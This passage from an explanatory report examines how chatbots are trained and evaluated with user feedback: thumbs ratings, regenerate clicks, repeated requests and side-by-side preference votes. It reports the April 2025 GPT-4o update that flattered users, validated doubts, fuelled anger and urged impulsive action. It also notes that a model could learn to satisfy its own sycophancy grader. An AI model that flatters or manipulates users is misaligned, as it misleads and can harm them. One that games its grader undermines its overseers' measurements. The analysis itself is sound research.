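OpenAI had a more public failure with a reward based on users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

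The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considered that signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI had probably used thumbs in training before, since its first statement after the rollback described them as one of the user signals it uses to teach its models how to behave.

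Before launch, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it says the testers didn't explicitly flag the problem, partly because some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI went by the users' reactions rather than the testers' impressions and released the update.

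*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, based on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said users in the A/B test had preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy, apparently before the launch. If so, some staff had identified the problem more clearly than OpenAI's account suggests.

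The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs up during training, then used thumbs as one measure of whether users liked it. A model trained this way should score well on that measure even if its advice has got worse. Side-by-side preferences, another measure, also record what people like at that moment. Meta's live test had the same limitation because it counted the hearts that the chatbot was trained to earn, but Han and colleagues scored helpfulness and safety separately.

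Users complained soon after the update reached everyone. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### How far the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI can be sure of what it changed, what its tests showed and how the released model behaved, but it is less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. It believed they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought thumbs feedback had "likely" made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases,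 but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Adding a new reward could weaken an old one. In Meta's baseline, helpfulness had 70% of the total weight. Adding hearts at a weight of 0.3, with the other weights unchanged, reduced helpfulness's share to 54%. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights for GPT-4o, so nobody outside the company can do the same calculation.

To find out how much the thumbs contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them, as Meta did with hearts. OpenAI didn't report such a comparison in either of its statements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But they also report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. Those included the March version that OpenAI had just restored, which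 came before the new thumbs reward, so the reward can't explain all of the sycophancy.

There is still good reason to suspect that training on thumbs ratings affected ChatGPT's behavior. Meta's experiment shows that rewarding quick positive reactions can change a chatbot's manner, and Anthropic's data shows that people often approve of conversations that may distort their beliefs. Neither result measures the size of the effect in ChatGPT.

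OpenAI later traced a different fault much more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins so often. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality scored the answers with creatures higher. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

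OpenAI could test the thumbs reward the same way, by taking pairs of answers to the same message, one flattering and one plain, and checking which one the reward scores higher. That would show whether the reward encouraged flattery, but OpenAI would still need to train a model without the reward to measure how much difference it made.

### What OpenAI has said about thumbs since

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, reports that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It doesn't explain what changed, but it mentions that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a doubtful safeguard against sycophancy, since the version OpenAI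 withdrew had apparently done well on that measure.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, describes a more direct remedy, which was to score answers for sycophancy and use the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In preliminary measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The reduction would be less convincing if the same grader was used both to train the model and to measure the result, because the model could have learned to score well with that grader in particular.

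A penalty for sycophancy can offset a bias in thumbs ratings without removing them from training, and the card doesn't mention them when it describes the remedy. According to the card, OpenAI still learned from users in other ways. The system that decides which GPT-5 model answers a message trains on data such as how often people prefer a response and when they switch models.

In August 2026, OpenAI's help page still included the term that lets it train on rated conversations, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly how it uses the ratings themselves or how much weight thumbs now have. It could use a thumbs down to lower an answer's reward directly, or staff could use it to find a bad answer and correct it by hand. The second use would be less likely to teach a model to flatter, because someone would judge the answer before the model learned from it.

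## The regenerate button at Chai, and repeated requests elsewhere

Users who never rate an answer with a thumb or a heart may still ask for another one, either by clicking "regenerate" or by typing the request again. These behavioural signals take no extra time from the user and are far more common than ratings, but they are much harder to interpret.

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, was early to train on users' actions. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned those actions into a label for every answer. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, which is very weak by today's standards, so the size of the gains is now mostly of historical interest, but the problems with the labels haven't changed.

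The researchers tried three kinds of label:

- **Retry:** an answer got a 0 if the user regenerated it at least once, and a 1 otherwise.
- **Continuation:** the last answer in a conversation got a 0 and every earlier one a 1, on the theory that people stop when they are bored. A later version gave the last two answers a 0.
- **Stars:** the app asked users to rate 5% of answers from one to four stars, and the label depended on the rating.

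The first two labels cover every answer without asking users anything, but some of these labels are wrong for predictable reasons. For example, Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, so an answer could get a 0 for continuation because the user had run out of messages.

The researchers trained small reward models to predict these labels. For each user message, the chatbot produced four candidate answers, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself stayed the same, unlike Meta's, which learned from its scores.

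### Longer chats or more return visits

Chai tested each reward model on randomly chosen users for about 12 hours and compared the average length of their conversations with that of users without one. With 12 million training examples, the continuation label made conversations 51% longer and the retry label 21% longer. This comparison favours the continuation label, because predicting whether a user will continue is almost the same as predicting conversation length. The researchers therefore ran a second test on new users for 30 days.

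| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of answers retried | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retry label barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as the continuation label did. If the paper's margins are standard errors, this difference in retention is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be due to chance. All the figures are relative to users without a reward model. If 10% of those users were still active on day 30, a 30% improvement would raise that to 13%.

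Chai usually ran the 30-day test only on a reward model that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. The retry label would have failed that requirement, so Chai would have missed its effect on retention. It's unclear why the label worked so well. Retries fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so fewer retries can't explain the difference. The paper is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results.

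Stars were the least useful label. Counting three or four stars as good lengthened conversations by about 10%, but counting only four stars had no clear effect. Users gave four stars in 84% of ratings, so the few low ratings probably held most of the useful information.

At a sampling rate of 5%, a free user who sent all 70 messages would see three or four requests for a star rating a day. Irvine and colleagues don't report how many people answered, or whether the requests put anyone off. They did find that an extra second of waiting before each answer shortened conversations by 3%, and two extra seconds by 6%. Chai could have measured the effect of its star prompts in the same way, by turning them off for a random group of users.

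Longer conversations may not be better, either. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, ran a similar experiment with BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, and checked what the selected answers were like. When they chose answers likely to get any reply, 24.5% were controversial, compared with 17% for the ordinary chatbot, and 12.5% were unfriendly, compared with 9%. Human judges did not prefer these answers to the ordinary chatbot's. When they instead chose answers likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words, only 8.5% were controversial and 6% unfriendly, and the judges did prefer them. People apparently reply to provocation as well as to good conversation. Irvine and colleagues report no such check on Chai's answers.

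### What a click on "regenerate" can mean

Chai's retry label treats every click as a complaint, but there are at least four reasons to regenerate an answer. What the user does next can help to tell them apart:

- **The answer was bad.** The user will probably continue from the new version or copy it, and may also add a correction.
- **The user was curious about alternatives.** They may look at the second version and return to the first, which was good enough all along.
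- **Something broke.** The answer stopped halfway or never appeared, and the user accepts the first complete version. The server's error log can often confirm this.
- **The user wanted several versions.** Someone who needs a slogan may regenerate six times in a row and copy three of the results.

Only the first case clearly counts against the original answer. In the second, the user has compared two answers and chosen the original, so Chai's label would be the opposite of the user's preference. Knowing about a technical failure helps the engineers who run the servers but reveals little about the model's writing. When a user collects variants, the versions they copy are probably better than those they leave, but asking for more versions doesn't mean the first one failed.

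The version a user continues from is the most useful clue to which one they prefer. But if the new version replaces the old one on the screen, users continue from the new one by default, even if they like both equally. Going back to the old version is stronger evidence because it takes a deliberate click. Copying is good evidence too, but a product may record only clicks on its copy button and miss text that users select by hand. Programmers leave a clearer record when they accept a suggestion into their code.

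Timing also helps explain why someone regenerated an answer. A user who regenerates a long answer two seconds after it appears can't have read it. They may have reacted to its length or format, or noticed a mistake in their own request.

In 2023, ChatGPT asked users whether the new answer was better, worse or the same. Their replies settled some of these cases, but users saw a prompt after each regeneration. A company could instead ask after a small random sample of regenerations, and use the replies to estimate, rather than guess, how often a click means a bad answer. The estimate would still suffer from non-response bias.

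Retry labels can be useful even when many are wrong. If people regenerate at random out of curiosity, the errors weaken the signal without reversing it, and millions of examples can make up for that. Errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. If users often regenerate funny answers to see another joke, a reward model will learn to give humour lower scores.

### Repeated requests in Tencent's chatbot

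People can also ask again by typing. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied how often users of a Chinese AI assistant do this. The project page for *UXBench* (2026) identifies the assistant as Tencent's Yuanbao. The users studied had joined a programme that lets researchers study their conversations, so they may differ from other Yuanbao users.

Users gave explicit feedback, such as a like or dislike, on only 0.40% of a random sample of 400,000 turns (about 1,600), according to usability expert Jakob Nielsen's (2026) account of the study in *UX Roundup*. That is close to the 0.6% for Google's coding assistant. Actions such as sharing an answer were much more common, but Hong and colleagues warn that they are ambiguous, since a user may share an answer because it is excellent or because it is ridiculous.

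The researchers then searched 40,000 sessions for six signs of dissatisfaction. They found 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones, 756 cases of skimming, 199 complaints, 187 dismissals and 65 clicks on "dislike". Repeats and rephrasings made up 93% of the total and outnumbered dislikes by more than 230 to one.

They identified repeats and rephrasings by how closely a message's wording resembled the user's previous one. This can mistake a new request for a repeat. Two messages that begin "Translate this sentence" but contain different sentences could look like a repeat, even if both translations were perfect. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, give an example from ChatGPT. A user asked for 20 themes for a summer camp, then for 20 more creative ones, then typed "give me 20 more". The researchers classified the last message as a second attempt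 at the same task, but the user may have liked the second list and wanted a longer one, much like someone who regenerates a response to collect variants.

Chai's continuation label would also have treated many of these cases the opposite way. If a user repeats a request because the answer was useless, the conversation continues, so the useless answer gets a 1.

An answer counts as skimmed when the user's next message arrives within both 30 seconds and 0.15 seconds per unit of the answer's length, presumably per character. Above 200 characters, only the 30-second limit matters. Disliked answers in the benchmark averaged 836 characters, so a typical answer counts as skimmed if the user replies within 30 seconds. If the time is measured from when the answer is complete, the rule will also count people who read the text as it appeared.

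### Rules learned from people who click "dislike"

Hong and colleagues developed these rules by examining the turns around explicit dislikes, and set the skimming limits using cases just before a dislike. The rules are therefore based on real dissatisfaction, but they may also share the dislike button's non-response bias, since the people who click it may be unusually impatient or willing to complain. If dissatisfied users who never click tend to reread the answer and patiently ask something else, the rules will miss them.

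A rule can also fit dislikes well and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose that users reply quickly after 60% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, and that 85% of answers are good. Out of 1,000 answers, the rule would flag 90 bad ones and 170 good ones, so about two-thirds of the users it labels dissatisfied would be satisfied. Dislikes can be used to estimate the 60%, but estimating the 20% requires counting how often the rule flags answers that users liked. The researchers could have done this, since the benchmark draws on 33,253 liked conversations as well as 38,331 disliked ones, but the paper doesn't report the comparison.

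The researchers used a language model to check the cases that the rules flagged, but they don't say how accurate it was. They also asked three people with call-centre experience to judge sets of 50 answers without seeing the users' ratings. Their judgements matched the ratings 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So even explicit ratings are hard for an outsider to predict, and this test didn't cover repeats or skimming.

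Nielsen calls behaviour "the real ground truth" and advises product teams to track skimming and rephrasing, which he considers better measures of usability than ratings. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Hong and colleagues themselves used likes and dislikes for their two largest tests, and trained a model on about 17,000 explicit ratings to predict user satisfaction.

Complaints in words are easier to interpret but much rarer. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a later benchmark, users complain explicitly in 11.5% of cases and try to recover from the problem in 39.7%. Because the cases were selected, these figures show that people try again more often than they complain, but not how often they do either in ordinary use.

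### Criticism in the next message

A user who types a reply may explain what was wrong, which a click can't do. Nam and colleagues looked for emotion in developers' messages, but a polite request like "could you label the y-axis?" is also feedback on a chart. Feedback is common when such requests are included. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that a language model detected feedback in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats, and in 454 of 1,000 from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models.

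Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined the same two collections more closely. They labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations by hand, and found that more than half of these later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Only about 30% of the messages their automatic detector marked as negative were also negative according to the human labels, and the detector found 58% of the messages that humans had labelled negative. The paper's tables give different counts of the test messages that contained feedback, so these percentages are uncertain, but the detector was inaccurate in all the reported results.

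In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A company that rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some that broke the rules. In Anthropic's thumbs data, users also approved of conversations that may harm them.

The researchers then tested whether the criticism could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations for each experiment and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers for smaller models to imitate. In the first version, it answered randomly chosen requests. In the second, it answered requests where the user had criticised the original answer, but without seeing the criticism. In the third, it saw the criticism and tried to address it. They also tried a simpler method called KTO, which trains a model towards answers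 that drew praise and away from those that drew criticism.

These results are for one small model, Vicuna-7B, with data from WildChat. MT-Bench has short questions, and WildBench has longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Towards praise, away from criticism | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
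| New answers to criticised requests, criticism hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers to criticised requests, criticism shown | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the criticism gave the best result on short questions and the worst on long ones. With WildChat data, the other small model, Mistral-7B, also did best on short questions after training on new answers that addressed the criticism. This training greatly improved its WildBench score too, but only to 31.8, compared with 56.2 after training on answers to random requests. If criticism reliably pointed to the model's weaknesses, training on criticised requests should have beaten training on random ones in both tests.

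Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. Another of their experiments supports this, using a reward model to compare new answers written with and without the criticism. The reward model preferred the answer written with the criticism 44% of the time when it was given the criticism, but only 9% of the time when it was given just the original request. Much of the criticism was probably a new requirement. If a user asks for a chart and then for labels in French, French labels improve the second answer, but the model shouldn't add them the next time someone asks for a chart.

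### Why another team got better results

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a model on user replies from the same WildChat collection and reported large gains. They classified 27% of user messages as new attempts that included feedback, 5% as new attempts without feedback, and only 1% as positive feedback. They had a small Llama model rewrite its answer using the user's reply, then trained the same model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model also received a short summary of each user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations.

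To test the result, another AI model judged whether a given user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original. The Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. Ten people each compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one about 73% of the time. The paper also reports gains in mathematics and science, but those came from simulated users who pointed out errors, so they aren't evidence about real replies.

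Filtering explains much of the difference between the two studies. Jin and colleagues kept only users who gave meaningful feedback, and left out very long conversations and people with more than 100 chats. They also discarded any rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original, and other examples that looked low in quality. In their comparison, the win rate rose by 23.4 points with this quality filter but only 2.5 points without it, much closer to Liu and colleagues' disappointing results.

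The filter also makes it harder to know how much the users contributed, because the reward model favored some answers regardless of what users said. When the researchers trained on its scores without any replies or information about the user, the win rate still reached 47.9%. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing the replies, the win rate reached 46.3%. About 14 of the 19.5 points gained by the main method could therefore be gained without reading what users had said.

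The tests differed too. Jin and colleagues' main test scored answers on how well they suited a particular user, while Liu and colleagues used fixed questions with no user history. On AlpacaEval, a fixed set of questions, Jin and colleagues' model scored almost the same whether it had learned from the replies (35.2%) or not (34.7%). The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. A model seems to learn more from a user's reply about what that user wants than about how to answer everyone else.

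The training methods may also matter. Liu and colleagues mostly trained models to imitate good answers, whereas Jin and colleagues trained theirs to prefer one answer to another, which worked better than imitation in their own comparison. Neither team tried the other's full method, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

Jin and colleagues also trained one model on a few conversations each from 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from only 10. The model trained on more users did better, and its advantage grew with more data. A company that collects replies from whoever writes the most could therefore end up with a worse model despite having plenty of data.

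## ChatGPT's "Which response do you prefer?" prompts

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to the same message and asks, "Which response do you prefer?" Without this question, a company can only guess which answer a user liked better from clicks on "regenerate" and repeated requests.

### What the user sees

ChatGPT sometimes answers a message, such as a request for a spreadsheet formula, with two responses side by side. The user reads both, clicks on the one they prefer and carries on. Because the user is asked to choose before trying either formula, the vote records how good the formulas look rather than whether they work.

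The prompt's wording has varied. Users in *Stupid Feature*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, saw "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Users in another thread, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, saw a message that they were giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT and that the answers might take a moment to load.

Reading two 300-word answers takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute. A user in a hurry can click on either answer without reading both, and OpenAI would receive a vote that looks like any other.

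It's also unclear what triggers the prompt. A user in *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"* at first saw it only after giving an answer a thumbs down, but later saw it after just sending the next message. If OpenAI changed the trigger, the early votes came from conversations that were already going badly and aren't comparable with later ones.

The same user found that both answers stayed in the conversation and small arrows under the last reply led back to the one not chosen. In *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows*, users report that these arrows disappeared from the web version, so people may not always be able to recover that answer.

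### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI uses side-by-side preferences to test new models. It also uses data on which responses people prefer to train the system that picks a GPT-5 model for each message, but it hasn't said whether that data includes votes from this prompt.

ChatGPT's training has used comparisons from the start, but the first ones came from paid trainers, not users. The trainers chatted with the model and ranked two or more answers by quality, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Users' votes have much the same form, so OpenAI could use them in the same way, but it hasn't said whether it does.

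OpenAI hasn't published the sampling rate, how it chooses turns, whether there is a cool-off period or how many people answer. It also hasn't said whether the two answers always come from different models, or whether it randomises which one goes on the left. Without these facts, outsiders can't calculate the prompt's coverage or judge how reliable the votes are.

OpenAI's data terms also don't specify whether choosing between two answers counts as feedback; they mention thumbs only as an example. This matters for people who have opted out of training, because giving feedback on a conversation may still release all of it. If a choice counts, someone who clicks on an answer just to get on with their work might release the conversation without meaning to. OpenAI also promises not to train on Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history, but at least one user has reported a comparison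 prompt in the middle of one. The policy doesn't specify what a vote there would permit.

Google is clearer about the equivalent feature in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Google's *Feedback* page says that users "might occasionally see" two responses to their prompt and that the feature, Inline Preference Voting, helps Google learn which outputs people find most helpful. When a user votes, Google records the conversation history, both responses, any uploaded files, the choice, the model's settings and which model wrote the response.

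Recording the model and its settings lets Google check whether a version lost because of the model or because of how a developer configured it. But a vote on the 20th message also sends Google the previous 19. The page describes feedback as always voluntary and tells people not to submit any on sensitive or confidential conversations, so users have to remember what they typed earlier. Like OpenAI, Google gives no sampling rate or response rate. It also doesn't explain how to decline a comparison or say whether users can call a tie.

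### What users complain about

Posts on OpenAI's forum show what can go wrong with a comparison, not how often it does.

Some users couldn't use an answer without voting for it. The programmer who started the *Incorrect use of UI/UX* thread found that a click anywhere on an answer counted as a vote, so they couldn't copy the code and test it before choosing. Another user with the same browser could select text and copy code normally but remembered having had the problem before, so it may have been a bug that affected only some people. While the problem lasted, OpenAI would have received votes from people who were only trying to copy something.

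Other users found it hard to choose. One, who started the thread *Stupid Feature*, received two answers that were practically identical apart from a capital letter, and at other times two that were both completely wrong. Another poster, who described themselves as indecisive, reloaded the page and regenerated the answer instead of choosing, and once hit the hourly message limit as a result.

The prompt also interrupts people at bad moments. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, an iPad user describes it appearing during a late-night Temporary Chat about a father's Alzheimer's disease. The user also complains that the narrow columns cut off the edges of both answers, so reading them means repeatedly scrolling sideways. When short of time, this user skips both answers or picks one at random. The user asks for a way to turn comparisons off, a comment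 box and a button for combining the two answers.

In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user objects to doing unpaid testing and describes deleting the chat whenever the prompt appears, which means OpenAI gets no vote and the user loses the conversation.

Random clicks make real differences in preference look smaller. When people who dislike being interrupted skip the prompt or delete the chat, they drop out of the sample. This creates non-response bias if they also want different things from ChatGPT than other users do, such as shorter answers.

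### Why ask for a comparison at all

To rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, users have to decide whether it is good enough, and their standards differ. In a comparison, they only have to choose the better of two answers. A comparison also tests both versions on the same request from the same person, so a difficult request can't count against just one of them.

People's standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found this by analysing 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They can choose either answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad.

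For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17% over the whole period. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time throughout 2024, although that share had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes. "Both are bad" votes also became more common among people who had been voting for months, so new users can't explain the whole increase. Chen and colleagues think that people came to expect more as AI improved. They controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of requests, but they didn't have the text of the requests, so they can't entirely rule out that requests became harder in other ways.

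This is good evidence for using comparisons to track quality over time. If ChatGPT stayed the same while its competitors improved, its share of thumbs-up ratings might fall. The results of comparing the current version with a fixed older one should be much steadier.

A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good, so a version could win 70% of votes and still be wrong most of the time. Presentation also influences the choice. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that periodically asks users to compare two models. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival (a token is a word or part of one) and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

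A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since they may be more complete. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tried to separate style from substance using votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. Answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary tended to win, even after the study adjusted for length and for which model wrote the answer. But adjusting the ranking of models for style didn't clearly make it match independent tests of ability any better.

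What people prefer may also differ from what helps them, which is the main finding of *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025). People in the study compared AI-written plans for solving problems and then carried one out. The results also suggest that asking for comparisons disrupts people little, since those who compared plans first were about as accurate and as fast afterwards as those who hadn't compared any. However, the participants had signed up for a study and weren't in the middle of their own work.

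### The Bradley–Terry model

When a company compares only two versions, it can simply count the votes. With ten versions there are 45 possible pairs, and some may never meet. The Bradley–Terry model combines all the votes into one ranking by giving each version a strength. If A's strength is a and B's is b, then

chance that A beats B = a / (a + b)

If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, A should beat B 60% of the time, B should beat C 67%, and A should beat C 75%, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. In practice the strengths are unknown, so a computer searches for the ones that make the actual votes most likely. Arena's *FAQ* gives three reasons for using the method: it has a long record with paired comparisons, it is quick to compute, and it is easy to extend with factors such as style.

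Leaderboards usually convert strengths into points, with a 400-point gap meaning odds of ten to one. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Scale AI's ranking by 19 points, so it would have beaten the runner-up only about 53% of the time. Many reward models use the same formula but score each answer instead of each model version, so a gap of 0.25 between two of Meta's helpfulness scores corresponded to a 56% chance that the higher-scoring answer would be preferred.

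The model uses one number to describe a version's strength on every kind of request. If A is better at code and B is better at poetry, their ranking depends on how many people ask for code versus poetry. The model also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Bradley–Terry predictions are also less accurate for versions of the same model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found in 1.8 million Arena votes that contests between such versions were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted. They attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, which then decide the vote. A company choosing between an old and a new version of its model should therefore compare them directly instead of relying on their leaderboard scores.

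### What forcing a choice does to the result

Suppose a company compares versions A and B using a prompt with no tie button. 40% of users can't tell the answers apart and pick at random, and 70% of the rest prefer A. Out of 100 votes, A gets 42 from the 60 users who can tell and 20 from the 40 who can't, so its share falls from 70% to 62%.

The smaller lead is much harder to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of votes that provides a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5% significance level:

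votes needed ≈ 2.63 / (A's share − 0.5)²

| Situation | A's share of votes for A or B | People who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can tell | 70% | 66 |
| 40% can't tell and may call a tie | 70% | 110 |
| 40% can't tell and must choose | 62% | 183 |

Random votes increase the number of votes needed by a factor of about 2.8. A tie button keeps guesses by people with no preference out of the count, so the company has to ask 110 people instead of 183.

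The number of extra answers needed without a tie button is much larger when the two versions are close. If 52% of the users who can tell them apart prefer A, the company needs about 11,000 answers with a tie button and 18,300 without one. A product as large as ChatGPT could easily collect either number, but without the button, 7,300 more people have to read two answers.

One argument for forcing a choice is that someone with a slight preference may click "tie" to avoid thinking about it, and OpenAI loses a useful vote. OpenAI could find out how often this happens by giving a random half of users a tie button and comparing their votes with those of the other half.

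### When one answer is always on the left

So far, people who can't tell have chosen each side equally often. Suppose instead that 60% of them click the left-hand answer, perhaps because they read it first. A's share then rises from 62% to 66% if A is always on the left, and falls to 58% if B is. With B always on the left, B would appear to be the better version if more than 80% of the undecided clicked left.

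A fixed order can create a winner when users prefer neither version overall. If the people who can tell the versions apart are evenly split, the one on the left still gets 54% of the votes. About 1,600 votes would usually be enough to make that lead statistically significant, and collecting more would make the company more confident in the wrong result. Choosing the order at random for each prompt fixes this, because the bias then helps both versions equally.

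Recent studies have found little position bias among human voters. Zilinskas and colleagues report that answer A won 49.94% of the 137,293 Compar:IA votes that had a winner. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because they also describe the dataset as balanced by construction. In a smaller sample of Arena votes in *DIAL* (2026), the first answer won 2,771 times and the second 2,659 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

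AI judges are more biased than people by the order in which answers appear. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, but all three AI models tested chose it more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. A company that used an AI judge to avoid interrupting its users would need to show the judge each pair in both orders.

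An even split between left and right doesn't prove that people read both answers, because random choices would produce the same result. Arena and Compar:IA also attract people who want to compare models, whereas ChatGPT's users are trying to do something else, and busy people may be more likely to pick the first answer. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only votes for the second of two code suggestions, because some programmers may accept the first without looking at the other.

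### Ties, "both bad" and skipping

Chen and colleagues report that 18.7% of the about 1.8 million votes in the full Arena log were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". More than a third of votes thus didn't pick a winner, which is not far from the 40% in the example. The figures aren't quite equivalent, since someone who rejects both answers may still think one is worse. Lee found that ties are concentrated among closely matched models, so the share of users who can't tell may be higher when a company tests a small update.

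Ties and "both are bad" votes mean different things, but rankings often count them the same way. Scale AI offers "both good" and "both bad" buttons and counts either as half a win for each model. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks AI-built games, does the same with ties and "both bad". In the worked example, counting half-wins would give A 62%, the same share as forced choice, but with less random error. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes alternatives that treat a tie as a third result, which becomes more likely as two models get closer in strength.

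Counting a "both bad" vote as half a win for each version is reasonable for ranking, but it hides failures. If both versions give dangerous advice about a medicine, the ranking doesn't change, though the company urgently needs to know. The company should therefore report "both bad" votes separately and, given how much people's standards rose on Arena, compare them only with votes from the same period.

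A skip button lets people avoid reading the two answers, and its timing affects the results. Scale AI lets users skip before either answer appears, so they can't skip because of what the answers contain. If they could skip only after reading, people who found the answers identical or useless would be the most likely to skip, and the remaining votes would make the versions seem more different, and more satisfactory, than they were.

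None of these companies has published how often people skip the prompt. On Compar:IA, users left about 208,000 reactions on 641,277 turns, or roughly one for every three turns. That is more than 50 times the rate for the thumbs in Google's coding assistant, but Compar:IA's users have a reason to respond. The site doesn't pay them, but it reveals which models wrote the answers only after they give feedback (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

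Scale AI's service is closer to ChatGPT because its users are having ordinary conversations when the question appears. About 60% of participants completed three comparisons or fewer. Scale AI may have asked most of them only a few times, or they may have started skipping, but it is impossible to tell which without a skip rate.

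## Copilot Arena: votes cast by accepting code

Programmers who use an AI assistant in their editor judge its suggestions all day, pressing Tab to insert the next few lines it proposes in grey text or typing on to ignore them. Copilot Arena, a free extension for the code editor VS Code, used these choices to compare models. It showed two completions from different models, one above the other. Tab inserted the top one, Shift+Tab inserted the bottom one, and typing on rejected both. Accepting a completion counted as a vote for the model that wrote it.

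Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), who developed the extension, call this voting "seamless" in *Copilot Arena*. Users voted by accepting code, as they would have done anyway, whereas ChatGPT's comparison prompt interrupts people with a question. The vote is both a behavioural signal and a comparison. It still burdens users, who have twice as much code to read and wait longer for it to appear.

### What it costs to keep the votes fair

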